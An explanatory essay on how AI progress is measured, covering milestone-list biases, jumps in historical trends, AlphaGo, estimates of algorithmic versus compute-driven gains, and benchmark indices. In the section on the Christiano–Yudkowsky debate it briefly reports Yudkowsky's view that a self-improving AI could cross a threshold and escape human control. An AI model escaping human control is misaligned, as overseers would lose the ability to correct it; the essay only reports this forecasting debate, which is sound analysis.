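Suppose that 16 important events really happened in every 20-year period, but that people remember only half as many for each period further back:

| Period | Real events | Share remembered | Events on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–65 | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| 1966–85 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 1986–2005 | 16 | 1/2 | 8 |
| 2006–25 | 16 | all | 16 |

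The list reads 2, 4, 8, 16, so the field seems to double its output every 20 years although its real output never changed. If real output is growing as well, the two effects add up:

1 ÷ (doubling time of the list) = 1 ÷ (real doubling time) + 1 ÷ (time in which memory halves)

If real output doubles every 40 years and the share of events people remember halves every 20, the number of listed events per year doubles about every 13 years. Comparing the list with an older one can separate the two causes, which a single list can't do. In this example, a list compiled in 1985 would include 16 events for 1966–85, whereas one compiled in 2025 would include only four. If nobody forgot anything, both would include the same number.

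Old achievements can also lose their status without being forgotten, because once a machine can do something, it no longer seems to require intelligence. People often call this the AI effect. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the founders of the field treated chess as a test of whether machines could think. Claude Shannon, who worked on chess programs in the 1940s, hoped the game would open the way to more significant problems. In 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, said that AlphaGo was a sign of powerful AI approaching but that Deep Blue's victory had not been.

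Such a change of mind can be reasonable. Deep Blue won mainly by fast search, which turned out to be of little use for most other tasks. But if someone compiling a list drops old achievements for this reason and keeps new ones, which nobody has yet had time to reconsider, progress will again appear to be speeding up.

### Kurzweil's curve and Modis's curve

Some writers fit curves to milestones over a much longer period. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that the gaps between major milestones have been shrinking since life began, because each advance helps produce the next. If each gap is shorter than the last by the same proportion, a huge number of milestones must eventually arrive within a short time. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that such a "singularity" would occur in 2045.

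Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that the gaps have shrunk but predicts that they will now widen. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, combined 128 milestones from several lists, including one by the astronomer Carl Sagan, one by a Nobel laureate in chemistry and one that ChatGPT produced. Modis then merged events that were close together in time, which left 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI in 2023. The next step was to define

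complexity added by a milestone = its importance ÷ years until the next milestone

and to assume that all 14 are equally important. With importance set at 1, the most recent milestones come out as follows:

| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing | 1458 | 311 | 0.003 |
| Industrial revolution | 1769 | 127 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, electricity | 1896 | 55 | 0.018 |
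| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 | 0.023 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| AI | 2023 | not yet known | not yet known |

Modis fitted these values with a bell-shaped curve, the growth rate of a logistic curve. A logistic curve is S-shaped and describes, for example, a population that grows quickly and then levels off. The fitted curve is now near its peak. If it holds, the next milestone would come in 2050–52, and later ones would be further and further apart.

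The close fit is weak evidence for this curve. The earlier milestones were so far apart that their values are almost zero, so the shape depends on about five points, and the formula has three adjustable constants. An accelerating curve fits the same points nearly as well and differs mainly in what it predicts for future milestones. On average, each gap in the table is 55% as long as the one before. If that continued, the next milestone would come after 15 years, in 2038, and all the remaining gaps would total only 34 years, which gives a singularity in about 2057.

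The choice of dates could also decide the result. Modis earlier forecast the AI milestone for 2033 and now dates it to 2023. Others might choose 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. The gap before the internet was 44 years, and the gap after it would be 38 years using 2033, 28 using 2023 or 17 using 2012. The gaps would be shrinking slowly with the 2033 date and very fast with the 2012 date.

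Modis considers the objection that people remember recent events better, and replies that nobody would have forgotten a milestone of the highest importance from the Renaissance onward. That is plausible, but it doesn't support the assumption that the milestones are equally important. The method measures how far apart the chosen dates are, not complexity itself, so anyone who thinks the industrial revolution mattered ten times as much as the internet will get a different curve from the same dates.

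### Measuring a jump in years

Following one quantity over time avoids the problem of choosing events. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020, used this approach to find out how often technology advances in sudden jumps. The researchers measured each jump by how early it came:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

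Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it is now 800, it has made 200 ÷ 2 = 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. When a trend looked exponential, the researchers applied the same method to its logarithm.

They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. They also called a jump robust if it clearly departed from any reasonable continuation of the trend. A jump in a short or erratic series usually failed this test, however large it was.

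Of the 38 trends they examined, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a century. Ten events caused robust jumps of over a century. These are five of the ten:

| Event | Quantity | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 years |
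| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 years |

The researchers deliberately looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures don't show that half of all technologies jump. They describe their result as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Some of the jumps also depend on how one extends the earlier trend. Naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and extending that pattern makes the *Great Eastern* only 11 to 13 years early.

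*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how some of the jumps arose from steady progress. Aircraft improved gradually from 1903, but they could not compete for the Atlantic speed record until they had enough range to cross. When they did cross, the record reflected years of improvement in speed all at once. The Wright brothers' first aircraft flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed the fastest liners reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

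Katja Grace also found that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The superconductor record, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new ceramics and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is right, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress instead of a return to the old rate.

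A technology's fame was an unreliable guide to whether it caused a sudden jump in progress. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than older explosives, but it is not clear that they released more per dollar.

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them easier to find in slow fields than in fast ones. Before 1945, the power of explosives had taken about a thousand years to rise fourfold, so an explosive 15% better than the last would have counted as a 100-year jump. A quantity that quadruples every year would have to rise by a factor of about a million at once to count as a ten-year jump. A fast-moving field like machine learning may therefore show no jump by this measure and still have had advances that would seem enormous in a slower field.

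### Chess and ImageNet

AI Impacts tested two trends in AI and found no jump equal to ten years of progress in either. For chess, it used ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other in thousands of games on standard hardware. From 1984 to 2018, the best program's Elo rating rose in an almost straight line.

The largest departure was a four-year jump in 2008, and better software caused only part of it. The association switched some programs to a much faster computer at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points. The jump on that list exceeded the jump on other lists, which had not changed their hardware, by roughly the same amount.

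Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov does not show up in this trend. Deep Blue ran on special hardware, and the Swedish list compared programs on ordinary computers. The victory is a milestone because a machine passed the human champion, which can happen at any point on a smooth curve.

People disagree about whether a straight line in chess ratings means steady or exponential progress. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) continues an argument that exponential growth in computing power sometimes brings much slower growth in performance, with chess as the example. Some readers had objected that a steady rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. The Elo formula supports both descriptions. If programs gain 40 points a year, the best one will have odds of 10 to 1 against the best of ten years earlier and 100 to 1 against the best of twenty years earlier, so a constant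 yearly gain in rating multiplies the odds by a constant factor. The choice of scale doesn't change the size of a jump when it is measured in years of progress at the previous rate.

The choice of scale matters more for the ImageNet contest, whose winning error rates were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. On an ordinary scale, the error fell by 2.4 points in the first year and 9.4 in the second. The second fall was worth 9.4 ÷ 2.4 = 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate, and it took one year, so AlexNet was 2.9 years early. On a logarithmic scale, the calculation uses the logarithms of the error rates:

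ln(25.8 ÷ 16.4) ÷ ln(28.2 ÷ 25.8) − 1 = 0.453 ÷ 0.089 − 1 = 4.1 years

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives rounded figures of three and four years, and six years on a scale of 1 divided by the error rate. The researchers prefer the last two scales because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

None of these figures is reliable, because the earlier rate comes from a single year's change. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 27.3% instead of 25.8%, the earlier rate would have been 0.9 percentage points a year, and AlexNet would have been 11 years early even on the ordinary scale.

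### AlphaGo and its hardware

AI Impacts left Go out of the 38 trends, although AlphaGo is the most often cited example of a sudden jump in AI. Go programs had improved for decades before AlphaGo. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* estimates that they took over 30 years, ending in 2017, to go from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best professionals.

Forecasts based on the earlier trend varied widely. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended that trend and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years, which was one year too early. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that, at the recent rate of progress, overtaking people might take about a decade.

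The Go data are also less consistent than the chess data. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that the programs ran on very different hardware. One event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores. AlphaGo used 1,202 processors when it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015.

Brundage tried to allow for this in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which he wrote just before the match against Lee Sedol. DeepMind had published ratings for AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. They ranged from about 2,200 points to well over 3,000, which is the difference between an amateur and a professional. The largest version used 280 graphics processors, while the version with one was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs.

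Miles Brundage adds that DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while a rival project at Facebook had one or two. Facebook's program and another called Zen had also begun to use neural networks and had improved quickly in the months before. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the reported trend, but that it isn't obvious whether AlphaGo was ahead of a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

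That conclusion fits the 2015 program better than its successors. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and that DeepMind's best program of 2017 was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. At that rate, the gain was worth 3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress and took five, a jump of 11 years. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more for DeepMind's rating method, since games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences at the top. He had first estimated the jump at five or six years, raised that to seven to nine after this calculation, and settled on about ten.

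On that estimate, Go had a jump of roughly ten years, the only one of that size among the three AI trends. Most of the jump came after the version that beat Fan Hui, although the publicity came with the match against Lee. The jump also came soon after a wealthy company entered a field previously worked on by a few small teams, a change that adjusting for hardware alone doesn't capture.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth trends

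In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky held a long written debate about what such trends imply for more powerful AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that an AI revolution would be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones.

Christiano expects the same kind of gradual build-up, though not a slow one. When many people are trying hard to improve something valuable, they find the easy gains early and then make smaller ones steadily. Big jumps mostly happen where few people have tried, as in Go before DeepMind. Since companies now invest heavily in AI, a system that could transform the world should come after slightly weaker systems that already have large effects. Christiano also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, with efficiency doubling perhaps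 every six months instead of every year, and then faster still.

Yudkowsky replies that a smooth trend in one quantity doesn't guarantee a smooth trend in its effects. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999, the reaction dies out, with less than a ten-thousandth of it left after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, it grows about 22,000 times over the same number of generations. A small change in the reactor's design can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or grows. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can improve itself may cross a similar threshold, with little warning from earlier systems.

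Yudkowsky's main example from nature is the human brain, which is built much like a chimpanzee's but has had far greater effects on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, so there was no selection pressure for useful halfway versions. AI developers are trying to build useful systems, so he expects them to find the halfway versions first. Yudkowsky thinks this explains why the human case might differ from AI but gives no positive reason to expect AI to progress smoothly. The human case still shows that a small change in design can bring a large gain in general ability.

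The historical record gives Christiano some support. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in single features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 in other trends. This fits the idea that progress is smoother in the things people care about most, though the sample is small and the researchers chose it for its jumps.

The first intercontinental missile is a harder case for Christiano. Governments cared a lot about how fast they could deliver a weapon across an ocean, yet the missile of 1957 was about 500 years ahead of the trend for ships and aircraft. Grace points out that someone who had followed rockets separately could have predicted this, because a missile must reach a very high speed to travel that far. People can therefore use a smooth trend in one quantity to predict a jump in another. This helps Christiano's case only if researchers know which quantity to watch,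 and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows this for AI.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also accuse each other of explaining events after they happen. Yudkowsky says that people who like smooth curves can always find one, for instance by measuring Go programs in handicap stones. Christiano answers that the Go chart dates from 2014, before AlphaGo, and complains that Yudkowsky treats AlphaGo as a successful prediction while offering few new predictions that could fail. Both complaints have some merit. Christiano's rule depends on where one draws the boundaries of a field, since Go was a neglected problem but neural networks in 2015 were not. Yudkowsky's view allows long stretches of smooth progress before a threshold, so smooth progress is only weak evidence against it. Even a clear bend in the trend, such as the one in measures of general ability in 2024, is compatible with both views.

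Christiano did propose one definite test, which is that world output should double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near its usual rate until AI is powerful enough to escape human control, because he thinks regulation and slow adoption will limit the economic effects of anything weaker. Growth at the usual rate therefore can't yet show which of them is right.

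## How much came from computing power and how much from better algorithms

Part of the 2008 jump in chess ratings and much of AlphaGo's early lead came from faster hardware. The same may be true of progress in machine learning as a whole. Since 2013 researchers have tried to measure the contribution of better algorithms, and their estimates of the gain for language models range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because some algorithms save more compute for developers who have more of it.

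### The growth of training compute

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated in 2022 how fast the training compute of milestone models had grown. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, quote three trends from that work:

| Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone models | 1952–2010 | 18 months | 1.6× |
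| Milestone models | 2010–2022 | 6 months | 4× |
| Very large models | late 2015–2022 | 10 months | 2.3× |

The very large models grew more slowly but started 100 to 1,000 times above the earlier trend. On these figures, training compute doubled about 39 times in the 58 years to 2010 and 24 times in the next 12. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, almost the same as the rate for 2010–22. Computing power per dollar has doubled only about every two years, so spending on training must have grown nearly threefold a year.

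Growth in training compute has been less regular since then. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 in 2025 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

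### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who set out temporal-difference learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that computing power has mattered most. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers first tried to program their own understanding of the problem. This helped only for a while, whereas the general methods kept improving as computing got cheaper.

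The best reply came within days from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who pointed out that convolutional networks work well on pictures because people designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears. Human ingenuity was still necessary, but it had moved from writing features by hand to designing networks and collecting data.

Later events support both of them. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks do, and they are now common in vision too, as Sutton would expect. But somebody had to invent the transformer, and its main advantage was that it used parallel hardware well. Sutton's argument is persuasive about which kinds of ideas last, but it doesn't show that ideas contributed little. How much they contributed depends on how much computing they saved.

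### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose method A reaches a certain loss with training compute C, and method B reaches the same loss with C/f. Then the compute-equivalent gain of B over A is f. If A needs 10²⁰ FLOP and B needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4, and switching to B is equivalent to having four times the compute. Researchers often multiply the gain by the physical compute to get "effective compute". This assumes that f is the same for small and large training runs.

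*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) is an early comparison of gains from hardware and algorithms in logic problems, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, machine learning, and optimisation problems such as scheduling. Grace usually estimated what faster hardware had contributed and credited the rest to software. Chess programs, for instance, had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, roughly half of that from hardware. Overall, gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, and mostly smooth from year to year.

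Some of the splits between hardware and algorithms were very uncertain. For example, the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold, and Grace could not tell how much of the growth was due to hardware. Grace also advised treating the estimates as optimistic, because the fields had good measurements or people had singled them out for improving quickly.

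Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known image networks and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 1/22 as many passes through the images as AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, or 1/44 as many operations in total. Efficiency therefore doubled about 5.5 times in seven years, or once every 15 months (Hernandez and Brown give 16). Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times as efficient.

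The figure of 44 depends on small choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if training had stopped there, the figure would have been 30. The choice of accuracy target matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that the compute needed for 60% first-guess accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks.

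In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law to the test losses of about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The law lets each parameter and each training token count for more every year. In the published version, they found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The 90% confidence interval is 2 to 22 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold per year.

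Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives their best-known figure, a gain of about 22,000-fold. That is 14.4 doublings in 108 months, or one every 7.5 months. Other writers often apply the figure to 2012–23, which would make the doubling time nine months. Nobody has observed a gain this large directly, and every comparison in the data shows a gain of less than 10,000-fold.

Ho and colleagues still credit compute with more of the progress than algorithms. They estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years in their text, and 17-million-fold in a chart. On a logarithmic scale, that is 58% or 62% of the growth in effective compute. They also calculated how much each factor would lower the loss if added before or after the others, and averaged the results. This method attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. The transformer alone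 was equivalent to about a 7-fold increase in compute, though the interval ran from 3 to 46.

### Looking for the 22,000

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study from MIT that they later revised, tried to reproduce this gain by experiment. They began with ablations, in which one swaps a modern component of a model for its older counterpart and measures how much more compute the model then needs. In a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, no single change mattered much:

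| Modern component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer procedure for adjusting the weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary coding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer way of transforming each unit's sum | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of the corrections | under 1.05 |

Four of the post-2017 changes also improved efficiency less in combination than their separate estimates predict. Multiplying those estimates gives a 3.55-fold gain, but a transformer with all four changes was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did because its other parts were designed for a different engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

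Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters on each token, raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The part of the loss that training can remove fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. When a transformer's compute rises tenfold, an LSTM's must rise by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to match the improvement. The transformer's advantage in compute efficiency therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, this advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest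 level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. The older and newer transformers, by contrast, had nearly the same exponent.

The gain from following Hoffmann's advice on model size and data instead of Kaplan's also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it from Hoffmann's formula, without training any models. Extending everything to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives this reconstruction:

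| Change | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's proportions | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.95 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

Gains multiply, so their shares add up only when measured in logarithms. On that basis, the two scale-dependent changes account for (5.86 + 1.31)/8.12, or 88%, of the 3,360-fold gain, which confirms the published figure. But that gain is smaller than the 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5, and the same two changes account for 72% of the larger gain.

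The total is very uncertain. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the calculation extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% either way gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even when the curve has to pass through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The two changes accounted for most of the total in all these tests, so the finding that a few changes dominate is more certain than the 88% figure.

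If anything, the share could be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold gains in large training runs.

### Why the rate depends on the starting point

Suppose a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer and then changes only the amount of compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the developer's models have a constant gain of 2, so the measured rate of algorithmic progress is zero. Compared with an LSTM, their gain rises by about 63% a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, but this growth comes from using an old idea at a larger scale, not from new ideas.

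Much of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured may be of this kind, since they attribute to the calendar year any improvement that growth in parameters and data does not explain. Forethought illustrates the size of the effect with figures from the earlier version of the MIT study. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, the gain over an LSTM reached 21,400-fold, doubling every seven months. The gain was only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, when compute was held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and nearly all of it came from the switch to transformers.

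Small developers therefore benefited much less from the same ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved by only about 20 times at 10¹⁶ FLOP, whereas ten years of Moore's law would make hardware 32 times as efficient.

### Selection, double counting and data

The formula of Ho and colleagues also assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with the best algorithms need less data and so use less, the fit will understate the benefit of extra data and attribute the improvement to the passage of time instead. The exponent on data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho's fit. The estimated rate of progress is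 the yearly effect divided by this exponent, so it could be nine times too high.

The full correction is hard to believe. A rate nine times slower would turn a 22,000-fold gain over nine years into a threefold gain, less than the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured even in tiny models. Whitfill calls the correction a first-pass estimate and adds that the bias could run the other way if the laboratories with the best algorithms also have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could look like 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether laboratories with better algorithms have more data or less.

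Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, raises a different problem in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which is that the same improvement can be counted twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had guessed in 2025 that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware were worth about a factor of four a year. Over seven years that would come to about 16,000, which Byrnes finds hard to believe. Double counting can happen when a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity buys more chips, drops to 40% because they are harder to coordinate, and then gets back to 60% through clever programming. Its engineers may count the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who also counts the new chips at 60% has already included it.

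Byrnes thinks that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer, amount to less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold difference. Byrnes suggests that this comes from factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning methods, 2.5 for fitting the program to the hardware and 8 for better data. These factors are guesses, and Byrnes disclaims any expertise in training language models, so they show only that slow progress in learning methods is compatible with the fall in cost.

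The evidence about data is better. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han trained combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On fairly easy question sets, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain and the newest design a 3.7-fold gain. They report that changing both gave a 1.57-fold gain per year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of 12 × 3.7 = 44. As in the ablations, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, and that much work on model design was meant to make large training runs possible, a benefit their small runs couldn't test.

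Some recent estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the most efficient models to reach each level of ability in 2023–25, and counts improvements from training after the main run. In the February 2026 essay, Ho guesses about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows why nobody can be more precise. Its direct estimates of the yearly rise in capability at a given compute budget differ by a factor of 16, and it covers too few models to test whether the gains depend on scale.

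| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–19 | 1.7× | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2014–23 | 3× | 7.5 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, 2012–23 | 2.1× | 11 months |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small language models, 2019–25 | 1.6× | 18 months |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–25 | 16–60× | 2–3 months |

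Catching up to an existing model can take much less compute than building the first model of that quality. In a method called distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a large one. Epoch AI cites a case from before ChatGPT in which the copy kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of the compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute that went into the large model. A high rate of catching up therefore helps a company that wants to match last year's best model, but it is weak evidence of how fast the best models improve.

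### A longer record

Douglas and Verstyuk go back several decades and treat researchers as a separate input. They borrow a formula that economists use for factories:

output = A × (computing resources)^0.2 × (number of researchers)^0.8

Here A stands for productivity. The exponents come from US industry accounts, in which research organisations pay about 80% of their value added as wages. Doubling the computing resources alone multiplies output by 2^0.2, a 15% increase. If those resources double every two years, they double output only once in ten years. The yearly numbers of AI papers and patents have grown at the same rate over the long run.

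The two researchers measured performance with an index built from 8,858 combinations of a task and a data set. The index rises when a record improves or a new benchmark appears, and it has doubled every two and a half to three years. They think it has grown faster than the number of papers partly because AI has taken a growing share of all computing. Revenue at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, equaled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

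They conclude that cheaper computing was the dominant driver, but that its effect was much weaker than people usually assume. They also find that the supposed AI winters do not stand out, which fits the steady appearance of new learning methods during those years. But the formula is weak evidence about causes. Any steadily growing inputs would fit steadily growing outputs, and they chose the exponents from wages, not from any test of what researchers do with more computing. The index also depends partly on how many benchmarks people create.

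### Whether ideas and compute can be separated

Most of the estimates for language models assume, in effect, that capability = A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. One can then find A by dividing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach's evidence that this formula is wrong and offers an extreme alternative:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

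In this version, better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T both rise from 10 to 20, which raises capability from 100 to 400. If compute rises first, capability goes to 200, then better algorithms raise it to 400, so each seems to have contributed a doubling. If the algorithms improve first, capability stays at 100 until compute rises, so compute seems to have contributed the whole gain. Averaging the two orders, much as Ho and colleagues did, gives algorithms a quarter of the credit. That is a reasonable convention, but no further data could show that a quarter is the true share.

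Compute also helps people find ideas. Forethought argues that when an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, researchers with large computers will notice it more easily. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's proportions work about equally well near 10²⁰ FLOP, so researchers had little chance of catching Kaplan's mistake until they could do larger runs.

There is no single answer to how much of the progress came from ideas and how much from compute, but an experiment can show how much compute one method saves over another at a given scale. According to the MIT reconstruction, a developer still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed 352 times as much compute to match even a transformer with Kaplan's proportions. That is about four years of growth in compute at 4.1 times a year.

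The same reconstruction suggests that if compute had stopped growing, measured algorithmic progress would have been roughly half as fast. Forecasters who expect algorithms to keep improving at the historical pace on a fixed amount of compute are therefore probably too optimistic. The improvement in 2025 without much growth in training compute is some evidence for their view, and Ho thinks better data explain it more easily than old ideas used at a larger scale do.

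## Capability indices and time horizons: whether progress has sped up

Estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. To find out whether performance itself has been rising faster, we need a scale that stays useful for many years, and scores on single benchmarks get close to the maximum too soon. A typical example is GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch AI lists scores of 35% for Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023, only ten points better than guessing, and 87% for xAI's Grok 4 two years later.

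*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a benchmark can't separate weak models that all score near 0% or strong models that all score near the maximum. Models now pass through the range between so quickly that no single benchmark covers enough of them to reveal a change in the long-run rate of progress.

### Joining benchmarks into an index

Examiners have the same problem when they want to compare pupils who sat different papers. Their solution, item response theory, starts from a formula for the probability of a correct answer:

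P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability of the pupil or model, b is the difficulty of the question, a measures how sharply the question separates strong pupils or models from weak ones, and σ is the sigmoid function. If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%.

Suppose three models have taken two tests, and only one of them has taken both:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
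|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | – | −1 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | – | 73% | 5 |

Let a be 1 for both tests, and let the easy test have a difficulty of 0. Solving the formula for ability gives θ = b + ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), so Middle's 88% on the easy test puts its ability at 2. Middle gets only 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 2 units above Middle's ability, at 4. New gets 73% on the hard test, so its ability is 5. That is 6 units above Old's ability of −1, although Old and New have no test in common.

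Ability rose by 3 units from Old to Middle and by another 3 from Middle to New. New would have scored 99% on the easy test, so the first gain would have appeared on that test as 61 points and the second as 11. Anyone who used only that test might have concluded that progress was slowing.

The Epoch Capabilities Index does the same for whole benchmarks. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

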